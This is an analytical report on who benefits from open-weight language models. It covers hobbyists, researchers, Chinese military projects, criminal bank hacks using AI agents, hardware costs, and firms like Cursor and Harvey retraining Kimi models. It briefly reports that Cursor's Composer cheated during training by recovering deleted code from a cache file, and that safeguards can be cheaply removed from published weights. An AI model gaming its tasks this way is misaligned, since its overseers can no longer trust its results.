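Most people who downloaded LLaMA or its successors could never have pretrained a model that good. Without the weights, they would have paid for a hosted service, used a weaker free model, or gone without. The value of the weights to them therefore depends on what a paid service would not have let them do, and on whether they had the hardware to do it themselves. The public record of these users is skewed. University groups publish their results and hobbyists post videos when something works, but failed projects attract no notice, and criminals and armed forces have good reasons to keep their use secret.

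### Hobbyists

In early 2023 a hobbyist could have done very little with the weights of GPT-3. Willison pointed out that a model of that size usually needed several A100 cards, which sold for more than $8,000 each. LLaMA 7B, compressed for llama.cpp, needed 4 gigabytes of memory. A Raspberry Pi with that much memory cost $55, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). By 2 April more than 2,400 people had copied Alpaca's code on GitHub. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told the newspaper that Alpaca became famous partly because its makers were first. Its fame is weak evidence of what the people who copied its code achieved.

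The practical gain could be small even for an enthusiast. Willison wrote that he felt the world was about to change when his laptop began producing text. But the useful work he mentions in the same article came from ChatGPT, which had taught him enough AppleScript, a language for automating Apple computers, to finish a project in under an hour. For everyday tasks, he already had a better model than LLaMA. LLaMA gave him a model whose internals he could examine, that worked offline and that no company could switch off. Many people clearly wanted those things, though it is hard to say how much they would have paid for them.

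### What researchers could do with the weights

University groups benefited more clearly. Taori and colleagues wrote that academics had struggled to study instruction-following models because no easily accessible model came close to OpenAI's. They saw two obstacles to training one on an academic budget, the lack of a strong pretrained model and the lack of good training examples. For their own model, Alpaca, they used LLaMA as the pretrained model and an OpenAI model to produce the examples. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

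Anyone could already send questions to a closed model through a paid interface and score the answers. With the weights, researchers could also change one thing in a model's training and measure the effect. For example, Gandhi and colleagues could have used a paid interface to find that Qwen solved more Countdown puzzles than Llama. But they had to retrain fresh copies of Llama on different sets of examples to trace the gap to Qwen's better problem-solving habits. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but customers usually can't choose the training algorithm or start from the untouched base model.

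Other studies require reading the weights directly. To find a substitute for missing fine-tuning data, Morris and colleagues compared a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which they could not have done with only the model's answers. Neither study used a model with more than about 3 billion weights, so these benefits came from models that a university can afford to run many times.

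Researchers can also keep one version of an open model and rerun it indefinitely, whereas a company may change the model behind a hosted service. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) makes this point in a comparison of two models as stand-ins for people answering a Korean media survey. Its main model was Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other was K-EXAONE, an open-weight model from the Korean company LG with 236 billion weights. The study ran K-EXAONE through a hosting company too, but because the weights are published, someone who doubts the results in five years can repeat the K-EXAONE runs on the same model if they can find the hardware.

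### ChatBIT

The best-known military case is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a paper in June 2024. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Reuters, 2024) that the group fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogue records to build a tool that would gather and process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. The researchers claimed it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

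Reuters established who the researchers were and what they had written, but could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or how much computing power it had used. The researchers did not say how they measured performance or whether anyone had put the model into service. The 90% figure resembles Vicuna's headline figure, which was based on GPT-4's scores for 80 questions, but Reuters does not give the source of ChatBIT's figure.

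It is uncertain which base model the group used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the original LLaMA that month and Llama 2 later in the year. Pakistan Today's version of the story mentions only an earlier Llama 13B. If the group used the original, they could have taken it from the leak, but Meta had published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

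Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules, which forbid military work and espionage. The company has few ways to enforce those rules once people have the files. A spokesperson added that the alleged role of one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the group had achieved much, because 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

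Pineau's comparison is weak because the trillions of tokens were for pretraining, which Meta had already done. Guanaco had needed only about 9,000 conversations to become a competent assistant. A better reason for doubt is that light fine-tuning changes a model's style more easily than its knowledge, as the Berkeley group found when it imitated ChatGPT. A 13-billion-weight model that sounds like a staff officer may still make the factual errors that intelligence work has to avoid.

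Meta had an obvious interest in playing the case down, but its reply is hard to dismiss, because Alibaba was already publishing Qwen models when the ChatBIT paper appeared and the researchers therefore had a domestic alternative. Pomfret and Pang found two more uses of Llama. Researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming, and another paper described processing police data with Llama. Like the ChatBIT paper, these papers describe research and don't show that any unit relied on the results.

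### Military use since ChatBIT

Purchasing records are better evidence of demand than papers, because they show that somebody decided to spend money. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises records that two committees of the US House of Representatives collected. In October 2024 the Chinese military asked for GLM models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, that it could run on an office network and adapt locally. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. In a notice of 10 July, it asked for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" in a cyber range, a practice environment for attacking and defending computers. The committees did not identify any live operation that had used DeepSeek.

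All the models in these notices are Chinese. Llama's marginal value to the PLA is now probably close to zero, whatever it was in 2023.

The outputs of closed models have also been useful to Chinese military researchers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one 2025 paper, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit judged outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. This precaution looks incomplete, because Reuters describes the code itself as sensitive. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a social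 media monitoring system, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

So withholding weights did not stop these groups from learning from American models. They still needed a model of their own in the end, because they wanted to use it on secret data. The same review describes a vision model that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank to fit on drones, so that it would keep working when communications failed, which a hosted service cannot do. A modest model on its own machines can therefore be more useful to an armed force than a far better hosted one.

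### Criminal use

The warnings of March 2023 were mostly about the misuse of generated text. Willison listed spam, romance scams, trolling, fake news and automated radicalisation, and noted that running a model at home bypassed the "thin layer of defence" that companies provided. The senators who wrote to Meta that June had similar concerns.

News of the most serious recent case, break-ins at several South Korean banks, emerged on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls the break-ins the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector and reports that they exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that the official count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 records by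 14 October. President Lee Jae Myung said that people without specialised skills could now hack easily.

Open weights seem to have played only a partial role. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, cites the security company CrowdStrike, which suspects a financially motivated, Chinese-speaking attacker. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that autonomously probes networks for weaknesses, with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. CrowdStrike also named Grok 4.6, a commercial model, and Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. An attacker who could already get useful work from commercial products would have lost less without the open models. The list of models also doesn't show whether the attacker ran the open ones or paid a host for them. The banks' own defences mattered too. Park reports that regulators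 found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, treats the break-ins as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. It notes that anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which the committee describes as having been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In 2023, LLaMA would have given a criminal almost no help breaking into computers, but by September 2026 a free download offered considerable help, a bigger change than any of the 2023 warnings anticipated.

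It is much harder to establish how often offenders choose open weights over commercial services. A company that hosts a model can search its records for misuse, close accounts and publish how many it closed. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a private machine. Counts of known cases will therefore tend to understate offenders' use of open weights relative to commercial services, so a low count would be poor evidence that offenders avoid open weights.

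### Memory and rental costs

A model's owner needs enough memory to hold all its weights:

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A model with a trillion weights takes 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. These are minimums, because the software also needs memory for the text it is processing, and quantized files contain some extra numbers.

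Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token, but all of them have to stay in memory. The GPU maker AMD (2026) calculated that K3's 1,561 gigabytes fit on eight of its MI355X cards. Each card would hold about 205 gigabytes of weights and another 15 for a million-token text, leaving more than a quarter of its memory free. AMD ran the model on this set-up and checked its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems, but made no claim about speed.

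Rental prices vary widely, even for the same type of card. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the H100, an older Nvidia card with 80 gigabytes of memory, actually rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the same type of card for as little as 16 cents an hour. Its lowest price for Nvidia's newer B300 is $3.51, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 rate at $10.85 in late November. The lowest offers are often for single cards that the owner can reclaim, which work for a small model but not for one spread over eight connected cards.

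The table uses the H100 transaction price, the November B300 price, and GPUTable's lowest prices for the other two cards. A month is 730 hours.

| Model | Memory for weights (GB) | Rented hardware | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 4 bits | 3.5 | None; runs on a laptop | – | – |
| 7 billion weights, 16 bits | 14 | One RTX 4090, a gaming card | $0.06 | $44 |
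| 1 trillion weights, 4 bits | 500 | 8 H100 | $22 | $16,000 |
| 1 trillion weights, 16 bits | 2,000 | 32 H100 | $88 | $64,000 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,561 | 8 MI355X | $36 | $26,300 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,561 | 8 B300 | $87 | $63,400 |

A trillion weights at 16 bits would in theory fit in the memory of 25 H100s, but data centres usually install these cards in machines of eight. Even the cheapest setup for K3 in the table costs 600 times as much per hour as running the small model.

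These sums cover a single copy of the model that serves a few people. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficient service, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, and renting 64 MI355X cards would cost about $210,000 a month at the same rate. Buying 64 top-end cards costs about 17 million yuan, or well over $2 million, according to a column by 快刀青衣 (2026), *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. At full load the cards draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's supply can deliver. Eight cards at the same unit price would cost about 2.1 million yuan, close to the 2 million minimum in the title of 张 (2026), *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*.

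Running a large model also takes skill. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* is a user's account of running the model on two servers of the kind people rent, with older cards. The user reports that a memory fault stopped one popular program from loading the weights, but a second program worked. The user published the notes to spare others the trouble, much as hobbyists had shared fixes for LLaMA, though far fewer people have sixteen such cards.

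### Hosted access

Most users can avoid the hardware problem by paying a company that already has the hardware. 张 lists six foreign platforms, including Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean, that had K3 ready on the day Moonshot AI published its weights. Moonshot AI's own service charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

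Suppose a small firm uses K3 to answer 10,000 letters a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. It would pay $60 for input and $75 for output, or $135 a month, compared with $26,300 to rent eight MI355X cards. Renting would cost less only if the firm answered nearly two million letters a month, which would require the cards to produce about 370 tokens a second, day and night. 快刀青衣 reaches the same conclusion for small and medium-sized Chinese companies, which would typically spend a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of yuan a month on the service.

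Moonshot AI was selling access to K3 before it released the weights, so such a firm could have used the model anyway. With the weights public, the firm can choose among competing hosts, including hosts outside China, and can keep using the model if Moonshot AI withdraws it. That protection may become more valuable. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and no government can recall the copies that hosts already hold.

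A host can still read what its customers send, keep records and refuse requests. This may be especially awkward for public bodies in poorer countries. A health ministry that has to keep patients' records on its own premises can't use a foreign host, and may not be able to spend 2 million yuan on a machine. It would probably get more from a 7-billion-weight model on a cheap graphics card than from K3, even though K3 is far more capable and also free to download.

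Anyone can get the weights of the strongest open models, so having them no longer determines who can use the models. Running one privately and all the time depends on hardware, but hardware is a weaker barrier to short jobs. At $36 an hour, $1,000 pays for about 28 hours of K3 on rented cards, and only the owner of the machines could interfere. A research group or a criminal with one well-defined task could afford that, but a hobbyist could not afford to run a private assistant all year.

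## Companies that train further on other developers' weights

Unlike ordinary users, a company that can run a hundred or more GPUs for months can retrain an open-weight model with a trillion weights for one kind of work and sell the result. In 2026 at least four companies, Cursor, Harvey, Cognition and Cosine, did this with models from Moonshot AI. None of them had a competitive base model of its own at the time. Three of them published scores for both the base and the finished model, so outsiders can see roughly what the extra training added.

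### Cursor and the unnamed base

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. At first it mainly sold access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also offered competing coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that a subscriber paying $200 a month for Anthropic's Claude Code could use about $5,000 of computing. A company paying list prices can't match such a subsidy, and Cursor was already losing money on individual subscribers.

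On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched its own model, Composer 2, at a tenth of Anthropic's price per token for Claude Opus 4.6. The announcement did not name the model that Composer 2 was built on. According to VentureBeat, within hours a developer known as Fynn recorded the Cursor editor's traffic and found the model's identifier in an outgoing request, though The Decoder credits Moonshot AI's employees with the discovery. The base was Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model with 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". A company that removed the identifier could have kept the base secret.

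Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor the next day in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains open models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Anyone could download K2.5, but Cursor may have paid to use it under this partnership, though the statement does not include a price.

### Continued pretraining

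The Cursor Research Team describes the training in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Continued pretraining is ordinary pretraining that starts from finished weights instead of random ones. Cursor trained mostly on computer code. It used most of the computing on passages of 32,000 tokens, then moved to passages of 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects. It finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

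The team also tested whether continued pretraining was worthwhile. They gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model a small, medium or large amount of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards. Knowledge gained before reinforcement learning therefore seems to carry through to the finished product, which is a reason to care about the quality of the base model.

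### Reinforcement learning on editing sessions

The next stage taught the model to work inside Cursor's editor:

1. The training software sets up a separate virtual computer with a software project and a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. The model makes several attempts, using the tools it will have in the product. It can read and edit files, run commands, and search the project or the web.
3. The software scores each attempt for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, and deducts points for unnecessary effort.
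4. It compares each score with the group's average and adjusts all the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
5. It sends the changes to Fireworks AI, whose machines run the updated model to produce the next attempts.

Unlike DeepSeek's formula for R1, Cursor's does not divide by the standard deviation. If every attempt in a group is correct, the remaining differences are trivial, and dividing by a very small standard deviation would turn them into strong training signals.

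The deduction for effort follows a curve:

penalty = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and Cursor chooses *k* and *q* to set the shape of the penalty. With the illustrative values *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, the penalty is *x* ÷ (1 + *x*). Going from one unit of effort to two then raises the penalty by 0.17, but going from nine to ten raises it by only 0.01. The model learns to finish easy requests quickly but can still work for a long time on hard ones.

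| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor (%) | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's figure (%) | Composer 2 (%) | GPT-5.4, run by Cursor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

The gain of 25 points on CursorBench is by far the largest. Cursor built that test from its own engineers' sessions and trained the model in the same software, so the test closely matches the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, the gain is 8.6 points against Cursor's own run of K2.5 but only 0.7 against the score Moonshot AI published. The results therefore don't show that the training made K2.5 much better at programming in general, though CursorBench may be the more relevant test for customers who work in Cursor's editor.

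During Cursor's reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. In the much shorter runs by Yue and colleagues, the number of problems solved at least once had fallen. Cursor's result supports the view that the limit they measured was due to the methods of early 2025.

### The share of compute that came from the base

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder instead reports that Robinson attributed a quarter of the *pretraining* to the base, which would exclude reinforcement learning from the comparison and make Cursor's share of all the training even larger. The technical report gives no compute total for either stage, so it doesn't show which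 account is correct. The eWEEK version is more plausible because it matches how Cursor presented its next model.

That model, Composer 2.5, came out on 18 May and used the same K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that its own "additional training and RL" made up 85% of the compute. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* attributes 7.5% to Kimi K2 and the other 7.5% to the further training that turned K2 into K2.5. A post on Cursor's forum mentions continued pretraining for this model too, so Cursor's share is not all reinforcement learning.

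If *s* is the base's share of the total, the company that retrains it spends (1 − *s*) ÷ *s* times the base's compute.

| Model | Base's share | Cursor's share | Cursor's compute ÷ base's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% | 3.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 |

If Cursor counted K2.5's compute in the same way both times, it used nearly twice as much compute on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2. It also used 25 times as many artificial tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, a model deletes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Composer sometimes cheated, for instance by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, so the larger training run needed more supervision.

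These ratios reverse those of 2023, when pretraining took far more computing than fine-tuning. But they don't measure how much of the product's value came from Cursor, because that value depends on both kinds of training. Cursor's reinforcement learning would have achieved nothing on random weights, which would have failed every task. Without Cursor's training, the model scores 36% on CursorBench. Each party could argue that most of the value depends on its contribution, and the shares they claimed would add up to more than 100%.

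A base model's marginal value can't be inferred from its share of the compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base accounts for 25% of the compute used to make a coding model that earns its owner $100 million after costs. If the same training on the next-best free base would have earned $95 million, the chosen base is worth $5 million to the owner. If there were no other free base, and the owner would instead have made a $20 million profit reselling a competitor's model, the same base would be worth $80 million.

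If Cursor had repeated K2.5's training instead of using its weights, it would have needed a third more computing for Composer 2 and about 18% more for Composer 2.5, assuming it matched Moonshot AI's efficiency and had no failed runs. Cursor could pay for the rest of the computing, so it could probably have paid for this too. It more likely lacked the pretraining data, the experience needed to make a first full run succeed, and the time, all of which would have been harder to buy than computing power.

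### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey sells AI software to law firms, and OpenAI is one of its investors. For years Harvey had sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. On 20 August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 for long legal tasks.

Harvey trained the model with Fireworks AI on about 1,750 artificial assignments, using no customer data. Each assignment has a short request of the kind a partner would send, a set of client documents, and a list of about 50 criteria that a good answer must meet. Kimi K2.6 graded the answers. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues resolved, plus a bonus for perfect work. Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter across the whole network and left K3's own weights unchanged.

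The training used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs for two months. If they ran continuously, that is roughly 220,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at the late-November rental price of $10.85 per GPU-hour. That is expensive for fine-tuning, but many companies that could never pretrain K3 could afford it.

Fireworks AI gives the main results next to those of the base.

| Test | Kimi K3 (%) | Tenet (%) |
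|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), all criteria met | 10.8 | 19.7 |
| LAB Contracts, all criteria met | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8 | 74.0 |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3 | 55.5 |

Tenet met every criterion on 19.7% of LAB tasks, nearly twice K3's 10.8%, but the underlying improvement may be small. If each task had 50 independent criteria, raising the success rate on each criterion from 95.7% to 96.8% would be enough to produce that gain. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows how strongly an all-or-nothing score magnifies small gains. Such a score may also reflect what customers care about, since a memo with one serious omission can be unusable. About four in five of Tenet's answers still missed at least one criterion. Tenet cost $5.92 per task and K3 cost $5.62, so the cost per perfect answer was about $30 for Tenet and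 $52 for K3.

The other gains are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Harvey's held-out set for LAB Contracts has 50 tasks, so two percentage points equal one task. On APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own software but took K3's score from the benchmark's publisher. K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in the same software, so the training accounts for 6.5 points of the 15.2-point gain and the change of software for the other 8.7. On tests of legal knowledge, as opposed to drafting and research, Tenet scored close to K3.

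### Cognition and Cosine

In July 2026 Cognition, which makes the AI programming agent Devin, launched SWE-1.7, a model it trained from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. In its launch post, Cognition acknowledged that K2.7 had completed 87% of a set of tasks that other models refused over human-rights concerns. The company therefore trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be more trustworthy. A company that trains further on another developer's weights may thus have to pay to remove unwanted behavior as well as to add skills.

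About three weeks later, Moonshot AI published the K3 weights. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports scores on FrontierCode, the company's own benchmark, which grades code on whether a real project could accept it. K3 scored 58.2% with no training by Cognition, while SWE-1.7 scored 54.6%. SWE-1.7 may still have been worth running because it was smaller and cheaper, but in less than a month it had stopped being the strongest model Cognition could offer without renting from a closed developer.

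Cognition then applied reinforcement learning to K3 to produce SWE-2, which LLM Reference's *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* dates to 10 September. Cognition could not simply transfer the special training in SWE-1.7's weights to K3, but it could reuse the tasks, graders and training software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' contrast between weights and insights would suggest that, for a post-training company, know-how is a more durable asset than weights.

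The British company Cosine sells coding models to customers that include defence contractors. Its chief executive told Tech.eu (*Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy*, 2026) that Cursor and Claude Code were "legally off the table" for many of these customers, because anything that touches classified systems has to run on the customer's own premises. Such customers are in the same position as the insurer in the earlier example.

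Cosine fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 into Lumen Outpost, using its own data and graders that reward clean code and skill in less common programming languages. Cosine's *New Lumen Outpost is live* reports, among other scores, that the model solves 76.5% of Java tasks within three attempts, compared with 63.6% for K2.6 and 72.0% for GPT-5.5. Cosine designed both the benchmark and the training, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison.

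### Time from base to product

| Model | Base | Base weights published | Model released | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 15 to 20 weeks |
| Lumen Outpost | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | By 13 May 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7-Code | 12 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 26 days |
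| Tenet (research preview) | Kimi K3 | Late July 2026 | 20 August 2026 | Under 4 weeks |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Late July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | About 6 weeks |

The dates for K2.5, K2.7-Code and SWE-1.7 come from Natural 20, Digital Applied (2026) and LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition*. The date for Tenet comes from Moonshot AI. For Lumen Outpost, the table uses the date of Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026). But the filename of Cosine's published *Lumen Outpost* contains the date 27 April, one week after K2.6 came out.

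Harvey reports two months of training for Tenet, but Moonshot AI had announced K3 only about five weeks before Tenet appeared. Harvey's account doesn't explain the discrepancy. Harvey or Fireworks AI may have had the weights early, or the two months may include work on earlier models.

The other intervals are short because the companies had done much of the work beforehand. Cursor had already released Composer 1 and 1.5, and ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* describes four successively larger training runs at Cognition. The table therefore shows how long a prepared company takes to adopt a new base model. A company that had to collect its first thousand tasks and learn to run reinforcement learning on a trillion-weight model would take longer. Even so, the slowest first product in the table took less than three months, and the companies had customers waiting.

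### Indispensable or replaceable?

All four companies started from someone else's weights, probably to avoid a pretraining run they were not ready to attempt. The Decoder suggests that Cursor kept quiet about using K2.5 because disclosing it would have meant admitting that Cursor couldn't build a frontier base model itself. Without a strong open-weight base model, Cursor and Harvey would presumably have kept renting models from companies that competed with them or could raise prices, and Cosine would have had much less to offer customers who can't use a hosted model.

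But the companies' own records suggest that they could have replaced any particular base model. Cursor considered three before it started training. It tested each on answering questions about software libraries, reconstructing a file after dozens of edits, and predicting Cursor's private code.

| Candidate | Library questions answered (%) | Error in reconstructing files (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code, millions (lower is better) |
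|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.75 |

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests, but Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor deliberately ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning changes those scores so much. GLM-5 was ahead of K2.5 on them, with 42.7% to 36.0% on CursorBench. Cursor did not fully train the other two candidates, so nobody knows how good a Composer built on GLM-5 would have been, though given these results it is hard to believe it would have been useless.

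Harvey went further and trained several base models. *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Harvey and a partner had raised the share of LAB criteria that GLM-5.1 met from 85.3% to 91.3%. Alongside Tenet, Harvey announced a version of GLM-5.2 for reviewing documents before company takeovers, another for extracting data from up to 10,000 documents at a time, and a version of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model that memorises a law firm's past cases. Training raised GLM-5.2's score on the takeover reviews from 46.1% to 60.1%. Harvey chooses a base model to suit each job. Cognition changed its base model twice in a few months, if the switch from the model behind SWE-1.5 and SWE-1.6 to K2.7 is counted.

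These companies probably needed a strong open base in 2026 but did not need any one file for long. If so, K2.5's value to Cursor was closer to the invented example's $5 million than to its $80 million. However, all three of Cursor's candidates came from Chinese developers. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, presents all four companies as evidence of growing dependence on Chinese models. If those developers all stopped publishing at once, the substitutes would disappear together, although companies could keep using the copies they had.

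Cursor took the bigger step of replacing the base model with its own, with outside help. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. By May the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. If Cursor meant ten times Composer 2.5's total, all the training behind K2.5 would equal 1.5% of the new model's compute. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model it trained with Cursor. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that the training used tens of thousands of GPUs. In August, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reported that the purchase was complete.

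Cosine also wants to become a "truly British AI lab". Its *Sovereign AI you control* now offers customers Cosine's own foundation models, further training of an open-weight model, or a new model built from scratch. This sales offer is weaker evidence that Cosine can pretrain a model than a finished model with published scores would be.

*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor's editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November. The editor's product page still recommends Composer 2.5 as the company's most price-efficient coding model. Ten months after Moonshot AI published K2.5, the company was still earning money from K2.5's weights, even though it had gained access to one of the largest GPU fleets in the world.

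## Developers that can pretrain their own models

A company that can pretrain a competitive model needs other people's weights less than Cursor or Harvey did. Between 2023 and 2026, such companies openly copied the architectures of published models, followed their training recipes, and trained on their answers. They also reused weights, but less often and usually for a specific purpose, such as making a small model cheaply.

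### Rebuilding LLaMA from its paper

The first groups to copy LLaMA's recipe could already have downloaded its weights. The cloud company Together and several university groups released the training text for a project called RedPajama on 17 April 2023 (Willison), 52 days after Meta announced LLaMA. Together said it wanted a model that businesses could use, which LLaMA's non-commercial licence did not allow.

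Meta's paper named seven sources of training text but spent only about a paragraph on each. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, describe how they filled the gaps. The largest source was Common Crawl, from which Meta had taken five snapshots and kept pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites. The paper did not identify the snapshots or explain how strict the filter was, so the RedPajama group made its own:

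1. They picked five snapshots, one from each year from 2019 to 2023.
2. They collected 38 million links from Wikipedia and downloaded 300,000 of the pages.
3. They trained a simple classifier to recognise pages of that kind.
4. They discarded every Common Crawl page that scored below 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had used.

The last step matched the amount of text, but nobody could check whether it kept the same pages. The finished collection had 1.2 trillion tokens.

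The group then trained a 7B model on Summit, an American government supercomputer, using 3,072 older GPUs. The GPUs did not support the number format that makes modern training stable, so the group had to lower the learning rate. The model scored 4.1 points lower than LLaMA 7B on HELM, a collection of language tests. Weber and colleagues attributed the gap to both the hardware and the guesses about the data.

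A second reproduction helps to separate the two explanations. Xinyang Geng, one of Koala's makers, and Hao Liu trained OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* on the RedPajama text with the settings in Meta's paper, but used Google's newer TPU chips. Their 7B model averaged 0.55 across a range of tests and so did LLaMA 7B. The two 13B models tied at 0.57. Weber and colleagues had seen their own model fall short on the same testing software, so the old GPUs probably did more damage than the missing details about the data. (Geng and Liu left out two tests on which OpenLLaMA did suspiciously well, because they feared that the answers were in the training text.)

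OpenLLaMA's first preview, trained on 200 billion tokens, came out on 3 May, 68 days after Meta's announcement. At the reported speed of more than 2,200 tokens a second on each chip, training on a trillion tokens would take at most 126,000 chip-hours, compared with Meta's 82,432 GPU-hours for LLaMA 7B. At $4 per chip-hour, that is about $500,000 for a model no better than one that anybody could already download. The retrained model's licence allowed commercial use, which Meta's did not. Someone willing to ignore Meta's licence could have used the leaked weights and saved the money, so the decision to retrain doesn't show that the weights were worthless.

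### Llama's design in other models

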